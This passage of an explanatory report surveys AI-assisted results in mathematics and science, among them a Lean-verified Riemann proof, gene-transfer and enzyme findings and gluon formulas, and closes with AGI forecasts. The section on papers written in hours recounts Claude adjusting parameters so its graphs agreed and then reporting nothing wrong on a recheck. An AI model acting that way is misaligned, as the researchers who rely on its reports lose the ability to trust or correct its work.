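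André Weil first proved the general theorem in the 1940s with advanced geometry. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary proof for a large family of equations. He constructed a helper polynomial that was zero at every solution, and made its derivatives zero there too, so that each solution counted as *M* zeros. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree (its highest power), so if the degree is *D*, there can be at most *D*/*M* solutions.

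Whole numbers have no derivatives of this kind, so mathematicians could not copy the method directly. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he found a substitute in a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Each transformation, called a theta lift, turns a highly symmetric function into one with a different kind of symmetry. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested a length of √*X*, where *X* is a quantity in the argument, but adds that nobody can judge the method from this one detail.

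Alpöge says he guided the pair to the right setting, "and then Claude began to leave me in awe" (NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle*). He acknowledges that he has not mastered some of the mathematics Claude used. He warns in a footnote that his description of those parts, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

So far, the only account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He has no obvious reason to play down his own part in such a famous proof, but Anthropic benefits if people believe Claude did the hardest work. Complete records of the sessions would be better evidence.

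### What the computers checked

Alpöge published the argument as a formal proof in the programming language Lean. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the proof, accepting a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on whether the writer understood it.

The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading one line per second without stopping would take 201 days. According to Understanding AI, this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic had earlier used an internal model to translate Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

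A successful check guarantees that the theorem stated in the file follows from the file's axioms. That theorem may not be the one people have in mind, as Aristotle's Erdős proof showed. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, was 98 or 99 per cent certain on the first day that the Riemann proof was right. But in an interview quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he warned that people had to make sure the Lean code proved what they wanted it to prove.

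Alpöge used a version of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, rather than writing his own. Loeffler and Stoll had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). In ordinary language, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The exclusion of 1 is a technicality. The zeta function is infinite there, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input, so the library assigns it an arbitrary one.

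A specialist can read this statement in a minute, but it depends on the library's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll's project had already partly tested that definition by using the same theory to prove a classical theorem about primes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also tested whether the new proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

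Someone could also fake a proof by adding the hypothesis, or something just as strong, to the file's axioms. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports Sutherland's finding that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The remaining worry was a bug in the checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs. But Sutherland used several kernels, written by different teams in different programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

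| Check | How it differs from the others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compilation | Uses Lean itself | No errors in 175,187 files |
| lean4lean | A separate kernel, written in Lean | Passed every file, after five needed a higher limit on computing steps |
| nanoda | A separate kernel, written in the language Rust | Accepted the proof in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof | Accepted the proof in about 3 minutes |

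On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the Mathlib library, endorsed a joint statement. It certifies that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers had worked from an inert export, a copy containing only the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. A day later, Sutherland was still running additional checks, including one of the full export with Lean's own kernel, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

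Sutherland's checks also cover a generalised hypothesis about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Keating considers the generalised hypothesis vastly more important than the original. The proof does not cover the even broader versions of the hypothesis.

The result is now very unlikely to be wrong. For that to happen, several independently written programs would have to share a mistake, or the library's definition would have to contain an error that many specialists had overlooked. By comparison, an expert can easily miss a gap in a 100-page paper.

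### What nobody can explain yet

Buzzard, who helped to verify the proof, called the situation ridiculous, because mathematicians knew the proof was correct but not what it was. Claude also wrote a description in ordinary mathematical language, but Alpöge withheld it, calling it an "unreadable travesty", and said he intended to understand the argument and write it up properly. Most reports say the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. That figure may not be reliable, because Alpöge later apologised for a joke about it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

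An earlier paper he wrote with Claude had also been hard to read. In August he had announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that you can describe it consistently with complex coordinates, as you can the surface of an ordinary ball. The accompanying paper was nearly 100 pages long, and Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, an organiser of First Proof, told Quanta Magazine that it was "so poorly written" that readers would struggle with it.

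Mathematicians have begun to work out how the Riemann proof works. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explanation by 22 November. Early reviewers say that a central idea is to extend to whole numbers the methods that worked in Weil's simpler setting, which mathematicians have wanted to do for decades. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a correct proof, once understood, would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that had been only partly connected, "something like a Rosetta Stone" (in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*). As of December, no journal had published a complete account that people could read.

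The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. On 22 November, the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the announcement historic, but he notes in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

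### Does it show insight?

Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that this proof doesn't answer that question at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford found it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects these reactions along with more favorable ones. Maynard thinks the proof could be among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it, although he told the BBC that he found it "slightly unsatisfying" to get it from an AI.

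Conrad and Radziwiłł have a fair complaint about how Alpöge presented the result, but it does not settle whether the proof contains insight, because a proof can depend on a new idea that nobody has yet extracted from it. People understood the ideas in the unit-distance result much better within weeks, because they could read it and build on it. If the same happens here, the lack of understanding in late 2026 will have been a delay in communication. But readers may instead find millions of lines of special cases with no unifying idea, in which case Radziwiłł will have been right about the mathematics as well.

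Another objection is that a person chose the approach. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to a very skilful jockey on a very fast horse, and said that Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. Some evidence supports this. In August, Claude took on the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge's plan and failed. In the autumn, with Alpöge choosing the direction, it took about six weeks. But Anthropic may also have improved the model in the meantime, and Alpöge did not say which version he used, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference was due to him.

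Alpöge's account suggests that he and Claude both contributed ideas. He recognised that Stepanov's proof was the right model and found something to replace the derivatives. Claude then did mathematics that he could not have done himself. Stepanov's method depends on the balance between *D* and *M*, and the wrong balance gives a useless limit. If the length of the chain plays a similar role, the proof could have depended on choosing it well, but this is only a guess until someone explains the argument.

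Sceptics can also point to the computing power. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, and Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* relays a BBC report that AI companies are putting tens of millions into such problems. But even that much computing power couldn't find a long proof by trying every possibility. If each step offered only ten options, a proof of 100 steps would be one of 10^100 possibilities, far more than any computer could try. The system must have had some way to recognise promising steps, which it may have learned from existing mathematics, as human mathematicians do. Large amounts of computing power would still have let it make far more mistakes along the way than a person has time to make.

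The most useful evidence will be the ideas and techniques the proof uses. In March 2026, Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that a solution will need new mathematics, or a new connection between separate areas. Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques. If the proof uses only existing techniques, mathematicians were wrong about what the problem required, and solving it is weaker evidence that a machine can invent concepts than they would have thought.

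Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may already have found another proof of the Riemann hypothesis without using AI. He had spent almost 12 years on it when a 900-page draft became public on the same day as Alpöge's proof. Masullo says the draft isn't fit for submission, but Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, considers it credible and without major gaps. Its approach is completely different from that of Alpöge's proof. If it holds up, readers will be able to compare two proofs of the same theorem, one of them written by somebody who can explain it.

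### Which standards the results meet

Amodei's description of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and the results of 2026 meet that part of it. These results also refute LeCun's claim that language models only retrieve what they have stored, since nobody had written down an answer.

The Riemann proof is the strongest candidate so far for passing the prospective Einstein test, but Alpöge did more than the test's human assistants are supposed to do. The October results may be better evidence of what a model can do alone, because OpenAI had about 4,000 problems to try and could hardly have had an expert steer the model through each one. However, the quasi-Riemann proof seems to rest on familiar ideas.

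None of the results meets the standards that require a system to choose its own question. Hassabis wants a system that can pose a conjecture as good as Riemann's, but Claude started from Riemann's own conjecture. Deutsch would ask why the system chose the problem. Claude worked on it because Anthropic and Alpöge asked it to, and Alpöge had wanted to solve it since he was a student. The unit-distance result comes closest to what Wolf wants from a B student, because the model rejected what most experts believed, but Erdős had supplied the question. Whether the Riemann proof belongs in Category C, with calculus and general relativity, depends on whether readers find a new framework in it.

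The results are little evidence of whether a model admits what it doesn't know. Lean made this admission much less important, because it rejects a wrong proof however confident the model is. A user without such a checker would still need to know how often the model had been wrong, but for the Riemann hypothesis Alpöge has published only an outline of the approaches they tried before the one that worked.

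## Open questions in science

Lean could settle whether the Riemann proof was correct because a theorem follows from its axioms whatever the physical world is like. A theory of nature, however, can be free of contradictions and still be wrong. Nordström's theory of gravity was consistent, but it implied that gravity doesn't bend light, and the eclipse expeditions of 1919 found that it does.

### Why answers about nature are harder to check

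A theoretical physicist who also helps to train AI models applies this point to quantum gravity in an essay for Science 2.0. Physicists already have elaborate candidate theories, such as string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experiment that chooses between them. An AI could write down a better candidate and still leave physicists without such an experiment. OpenAI's unreleased proof about Yang–Mills theory has a similar limit. It concerns theories in four dimensions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. If correct, the proof shows that such theories make mathematical sense, but it can't show which of them nature follows.

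Experiments also limit how many ideas a system can try. OpenAI's model could attempt about 4,000 mathematical problems using only computing time, whereas a biologist has to grow cells. Some laboratories are speeding up their experiments. Logan Wright's group at Yale lets Claude control laser pulses aimed at rubidium atoms and collect the data, and The News International reports that Claude can do a week's worth of human work in one night. This is possible because a computer controls every part of the experiment, which is not true of most laboratories.

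An AI can also analyze data that people have already collected. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes how Claude Code selected particle collisions, estimated the background and the uncertainties, and drafted the results. One analysis used archived data from LEP, a collider that closed in 2000, to measure how sprays of particles radiate. The paper presents this as a new result and, as far as the research team knows, the first that an AI agent has produced autonomously.

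A new measurement has no known correct answer to check it against. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) warns that an agent can reach a statistically convincing result through mistaken physics, and that checking a complex analysis can take as much work as writing it. One safeguard is to fix the method before looking at the real data, so that it cannot be adjusted to get the expected answer. Feynman described this bias in his story about measurements of the electron's charge.

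Many scientific questions also need a lot of work before anyone can start calculating. Alpöge could take a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis from a library, but "what is dark matter?" doesn't specify which equation to solve. In Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Daniel Harlow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says that deciding what to calculate takes up most of a project in his area, and that he has done about 95% of his work by the time he starts calculating.

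### The gene-transfer hypothesis

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of Gemini-based agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In early 2025 José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London gave it a question whose answer their laboratory had found but not yet published. It concerned cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that move between bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The tail attaches to a bacterium and lets the DNA in. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria, so it was puzzling that the same cf-PICI appeared in different species.

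Penadés's laboratory had found that the shells can combine with tails from different phages, which lets them enter different bacteria. After two days, Google's system ranked essentially the same explanation first. Penadés, who had spent years on the problem, was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer. The company said it did not.

However, Penadés's group had reported in 2023 that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, and the system had access to that paper. New Scientist pointed this out in March 2025, and Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published separately and the system had put them together. His group had originally assumed that a cf-PICI could use only tails made in the same cell, and the system may have found the answer because it overlooked that assumption. Einstein also made progress by dropping an assumption, but he did so deliberately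 and knew why.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reproduces the research goal, which was to explain why cf-PICIs, unlike other members of their family, turn up so easily in different species. They differ from the rest of the family mainly in making their own shells, so the wording also gave some help by pointing towards the shell.

In the same paper, one of the agents reviews another hypothesis, that cf-PICIs also travel in tiny membrane bubbles that bacteria shed, and lists several known observations in its favour. A good argument is therefore not enough to establish a hypothesis. Here, the laboratory's experiments identified the right mechanism, and the group published them in *Cell* later in 2025 with an account of the AI comparison. Penadés also told the BBC that one of the system's lower-ranked ideas was new to his group, which had started to investigate it.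 That idea would be more impressive if confirmed, because nobody knew the answer when the system suggested it.

### Formulas for colliding particles

Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a particular way. According to a textbook argument, some amplitudes for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, were zero in the simplest approximation. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and his colleagues were studying special cases in which the argument fails. They had calculated examples with a few gluons by hand, but the expressions grew rapidly and they couldn't find a general formula.

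Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that when the physicists took the problem to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula and a more powerful internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand and turning it into a paper, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026). Strominger said he might have found a clever trick the next day or never found one, and that for a moment he felt he was "working with a creative person".

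A sequel on gravitons, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), shows how much such formulas can simplify. One amplitude for five particles has 44 terms when written out in full, but in a particular range of momenta it reduces to a product of three short factors.

A compact formula can lead to a deeper idea. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor guessed a one-line formula for a related family of gluon amplitudes. Other physicists later proved it, and its simplicity led theorists to look for a hidden structure behind it. The 2026 formula may be a similar clue, but no accelerator can test it directly because it applies to complex-valued momenta or to a world with two dimensions of time.

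Alex Lupsasca, a member of the team who works for OpenAI, called the team's gluon result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Yet in October, Chandra and colleagues wrote that autonomous agents had not made a notable breakthrough in the field. Both claims can be true, because people chose the gluon problem, worked out the first examples and explained the result.

Claude had more freedom in a calculation that Anthropic announced in September. The physicist Matt von Hippel had challenged AI companies to solve one of several outstanding problems. According to *Some HEP-TH News*, Anthropic asked Claude which problem it was most likely to solve, then told it to calculate an amplitude for six particles at nine loops in a simplified relative of the theory of gluons. Loops are corrections that physicists add to improve their estimates of amplitudes, and each is much harder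 to calculate than the last. The calculation used between $1,000 and $2,000 of computing, and Lance Dixon, a specialist, validated the result. Claude appears to have used known methods. It helped choose the problem, but by judging what it could solve rather than what would be most interesting to know.

Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Francesco Zamponi used Claude to work on a problem about jamming, the process by which loose grains or foams become rigid. In calculations, two numbers that describe the transition seemed to add up to exactly 1, but nobody had proved it. Spider's Web's *Noblista użył Claude’a do fizyki. Tak powstał nowy dowód* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 derived most of the proof with little supervision. The physicists found inaccuracies, which the model corrected. As in the gluon case, the problem was already precise enough to state in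 symbols.

### The disputed enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents early results from a biology laboratory that the company set up in the spring. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for a mysterious protein.

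This resembles CRISPR, which biologists also first noticed as a strange set of repeats. People gave the agents their initial instructions and ran the experiments, but the agents decided which leads to follow. Picking out an oddity that deserves attention is part of scientific taste, so the claimed work is closer to what people expect of a scientist than the amplitude calculations are.

Nobody yet knows what the system, called ART, does. Early experiments suggest that it may be programmable like CRISPR, but independent scientists have not reviewed them. Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that the finding was preliminary and might provide a new way to edit genes. History is a reason for caution, because Japanese researchers described CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007.

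Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his team had been studying the system for four years. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports that the team had not published its findings but had shared them with Claude, which it had used regularly for three years. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had partly drawn on his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' input and that its biologists could not see such records. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre also said Anthropic's finding matched his team's work.

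If Anthropic is right, the agents passed an unplanned test like the one Penadés set, by finding something that specialists knew but had not published. If some of the Copenhagen team's data reached the model, the result is much less impressive. Outsiders can't tell which is true without seeing the training data and the agents' records. Either way, if Mestre's account is right, people had found the system first. Amodei also said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a similar but distinct system, so Claude was not alone in looking for such systems.

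### Papers written in hours

In the cases so far, people had usually chosen the problem or at least the kind of thing to look for. Sky News Arabia describes an experiment in which the models had more choice. A researcher asked ChatGPT and Claude for ideas in high-energy physics, then let them pick a topic and write a paper together. They produced a draft within hours, but people needed weeks to check the calculations. Sky News Arabia mentions no new principle or experimental test, so the experiment is better evidence that models can write papers quickly than that they can choose research problems well.

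*AI usage in string theory, a case study* (2026) describes how a string theorist had ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 write papers, section by section, about a subject that interested him. He thought Claude's paper might match a master's thesis that a talented student had spent six months on, but said it would need heavy revision to become a research paper. He preferred ChatGPT's, which became a solid draft after several more exchanges. He and others then had to check its equations.

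The checking matters because a model can hide a problem as well as miss one. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation Schwartz would have expected to take a year. It took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. But he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make its graphs agree instead of looking for the mistakes that made them disagree. When he asked it to check its work again, it found nothing wrong. This is the opposite of the honesty Feynman asked for, and Schwartz caught it only because he knew the physics. The model is now several versions old, so the episode doesn't show how often current ones do this.

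Physicists can't check every paper with such care. From January to October 2026, they submitted about 30% more high-energy theory papers to the main online archive than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual increase in the previous two decades was 8%. Understanding AI quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson comparing the volume of papers to an endless buffet, of which people can digest only so much even if the food is excellent.

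Slow experiments can't explain every failure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents unpublished research questions in machine learning, where experiments are programs the agents can run themselves. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and the original researchers may have preferred their own approach, but the results suggest that technical work alone is not enough to produce research that specialists value.

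### What physicists mean by taste

Suvrat Raju, a co-author of the 50-problem physics exam, sees scientific taste as one of the main abilities models lack. Chandra and colleagues write that physicists broadly, though far from unanimously, agree on which problems are interesting, and that agents don't seem to share this sense. John Sous of Yale calls the work of turning a confusing observation into a model "very artistic", and The News International reports that he thinks it isn't yet clear whether AI can run research from start to finish.

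In a talk that Physics World reported, the physicist Ginsberg said that asking questions was still entirely a human domain. He argued that language models give the consensus answer to a hard question, while physicists do their best work when they depart from it. The unit-distance result is an exception to his claim about consensus, though a person posed the question.

Physicists also disagree about what good taste is. 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026) points out that the best research isn't obvious, even to people who hire researchers. It adds that a machine asked for the model of the universe most useful for some near-term goal would probably not consider high-energy theory. An agent that seems to have poor taste may therefore just have different aims from the physicist judging it.

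Even great physicists can misjudge how fruitful a question will be. Einstein spent much of his last three decades on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that didn't work. Feynman saw someone throw a plate in a university cafeteria and worked out, for fun, how its wobble related to its spin. When his colleague Hans Bethe asked why it mattered, Feynman said that it didn't. A committee rating the plate problem in advance would probably have given it a low score, but by Feynman's own account, playing with it led him back to the work that won him the Nobel Prize.

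### Can a model learn taste from results?

One way to measure taste is to rate ideas before and after someone carries them out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 language processing researchers to write or review ideas. The reviewers, who did not know whether a person or a model had produced each idea, rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'.

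In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, each of whom spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. The model had been better at writing ideas that looked good than at choosing ones that worked. The model dated from 2024, and most of the projects were small studies of language models, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether today's systems can choose a good question in physics.

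Researchers could also use the results of such projects to train a model. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of ideas from published papers, along with experiments showing which idea had worked better. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on pairs published after the model's knowledge cutoff. On the language-processing questions, it picked the better idea 64.4% of the time, while human experts scored 48.9%, no better than guessing. Models without this training also did no better than guessing on the full test. So a model can learn at least one part of taste, predicting which of two methods will perform better.

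*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) tries to teach a model the broader ability to plan research. It extracts goals from research papers, along with lists of requirements for a good plan, then rewards the model for meeting those requirements. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the machine-learning goals. One sample task in biology is to plan how to find out whether a bacterial defence system works when it seems to lack a component. GPT-5-Thinking's plan fully met only five of the ten requirements. But the reward depends on how good a plan looks before anyone tries it, and that kind of judgement misled reviewers in the ideas experiment.

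Training on results avoids that problem, but it requires many results. Machine learning experiments produce them in days, whereas a new principle in physics may take decades to prove useful, and there are very few such principles to learn from. Published papers also leave out most failures. A model trained on published results could learn to recognise useful small improvements and still rate the equivalence principle poorly.

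Physicists also have few scientific revolutions to learn from, however. They develop taste by trying small problems, seeing some of them fail and listening to more experienced colleagues, and a few later recognise a much larger opportunity. A model that could test thousands of small ideas might learn in a similar way. The studies so far support the claim that models can learn from small results, but not the claim that what they learn will help them recognise a great idea.

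### What would match Einstein

To convince a physicist writing for Science 2.0, an AI would have to predict a new phenomenon before the data exist, giving numbers and uncertainties. The prediction would be recorded publicly and then tested by independent experimenters. Explaining an old observation would count for less, because the answer might have been in the training data, and the developers might have tried many theories before publishing the one that fitted.

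To match Einstein, an AI would have to make a confirmed prediction that follows from a new principle, of the kind in Shalyt and colleagues' Category C. A confirmed prediction alone would not be enough, since AlphaFold predicts protein structures that experiments then confirm. None of the cases here meets all these conditions. People had already done the experiments that confirmed the gene-transfer hypothesis, and the hypothesis explained one mechanism within known biology. The gluon formula is new and correct, but it doesn't predict a measurement. ART might become important if experiments reveal what it does, though finding it would still be more like noticing the CRISPR repeats than proposing relativity.

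The 1919 eclipse was a good test because competing theories predicted different amounts of bending for starlight at the edge of the Sun. Nordström's theory predicted none, a Newtonian calculation gave about 0.87 arcseconds, and general relativity gave 1.75. The two expeditions reported about 1.98 and 1.61. A theory of quantum gravity produced by an AI model would need to make a comparable prediction to satisfy physicists, even if it came with a good explanation of the model's reasoning.

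Einstein also stated in advance what would prove him wrong. He predicted that gravity shifts light towards the red end of the spectrum, and wrote that general relativity would be untenable if the shift didn't exist. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured the shift in a laboratory in 1960, five years after his death.

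## How close experts and forecasters judge current systems to be

Forecasts about AI are usually vaguer than Einstein's red-shift prediction, which physicists could test because he had said exactly what to look for. "AGI by 2029" might mean a system that can do most office work, one that can replace AI researchers, or one that could have discovered relativity, and someone may reasonably expect one of these systems to arrive years before another. Many of the best-informed forecasters also work for companies that benefit when people expect rapid progress.

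### Dates from people at the AI companies

Hassabis's forecasts are the most relevant to an AI Einstein, because his definition of AGI requires a system to be able to do what Einstein did. In February 2026 he said such a system was five to eight years away. HotNews' *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports that he thought the tools of the time solved only existing problems and did not generate hypotheses of Einstein's calibre. Asia Business Daily reports that he also faulted them for sometimes failing at simple mathematics. By October he told the *Wall Street Journal* it was two to three years away, which moved his expected date from 2031–2034 to 2028–2029.

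Hassabis's target doesn't seem to have become easier. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that by AGI he still meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, adds that he required original thought and regarded high scores on popular exams as narrow optimisation. But 程 gives Hassabis's forecast from early 2026 as three to five years, which would make the change in his forecast smaller.

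Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that on 30 November he called AGI the company's guiding ambition but said the term had no universally agreed definition.

*Гипотеза Римана* reports that Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, now puts the chance of AGI by 2028 at 65%, up from 50%. It links his revision to several results in late November, including the Riemann proof and an 83-page paper on quantising gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran wrote with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists are still discussing the gravity paper, and it's too early to call it a theory of quantum gravity, so it doesn't yet meet the standard that Altman put to Deutsch.

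In January 2026, Amodei forecast that his "country of geniuses" would arrive in a year or two, which means by early 2028 at the latest. His most recent essay, described in thezvi's *AI #197*, is about what AI legislation should contain.

All these people have a stake in the companies' success, and Alphabet alone plans to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects. But they have also seen models that outsiders haven't. Checking how earlier forecasts turned out is a fair way to decide how much to discount theirs.

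### AI that does AI research

Other forecasts are about automating AI research. This wouldn't necessarily require reasoning like Einstein's, because machine learning experiments are programs, so a system could run thousands of small variations and keep the ones that work.

In November 2026, several forecasters brought their predicted dates forward after METR, which measures AI capabilities, reported on progress inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives a little under a 50% chance that an AI in 2027 will be able to fully automate AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, apparently considers this more likely than not.

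In lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano predicts much faster progress within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research "the way it already has maths". Christiano helped to invent the method of training models on human ratings and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But he argues for slowing AI development, so his forecast is hard to dismiss as promotion.

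His comparison with mathematics is more doubtful. A model can use Lean to check whether a proof is correct, but there is no program for checking whether a research question was worth asking. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, good engineering was not enough to produce papers that specialists accepted. A system might still speed up AI research a great deal by improving only the engineering.

### What larger groups of experts expect

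AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the fourth round, carried out in December 2024. The organisers wrote to almost 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher saw a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

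When the question was about automating every occupation, the median was 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys, along with the possible overrepresentation of researchers who are optimistic about their field. This sample also probably has too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Their absence reduces commercial bias somewhat but also excludes people who have seen the newest models.

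The median date for machines doing every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that forecasters are adjusting too slowly, because a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier should do so now. But there were only three revisions here, and different people answered each time.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026, before most of that year's mathematical results. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. An expert who held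 both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panellists gave more weight to the higher levels than they had nine months earlier. A technology could transform society by doing routine work cheaply, so these ratings are not forecasts of insight.

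A newer but much smaller survey gives very different results. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. The survey defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it wasn't trained for. 22.3% of the researchers said AGI already existed, another 43.7% expected it within five years, and 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the researchers must have thought AGI needed a breakthrough but also that it already existed or would arrive within five years.

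| Forecaster | When | What they were forecasting | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities, including original thought | 2028–2029 |
| thezvi | November 2026 | An AI that can fully automate AI research | A little under 50% in 2027 |
| Researchers in the Cybernews survey | October 2026 | The level of a well-trained person on a wide range of tasks | Median answer in the range of 3–5 years |
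| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Better than about 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Researchers in the AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same survey | December 2024 | Automation of every occupation | 2098 |

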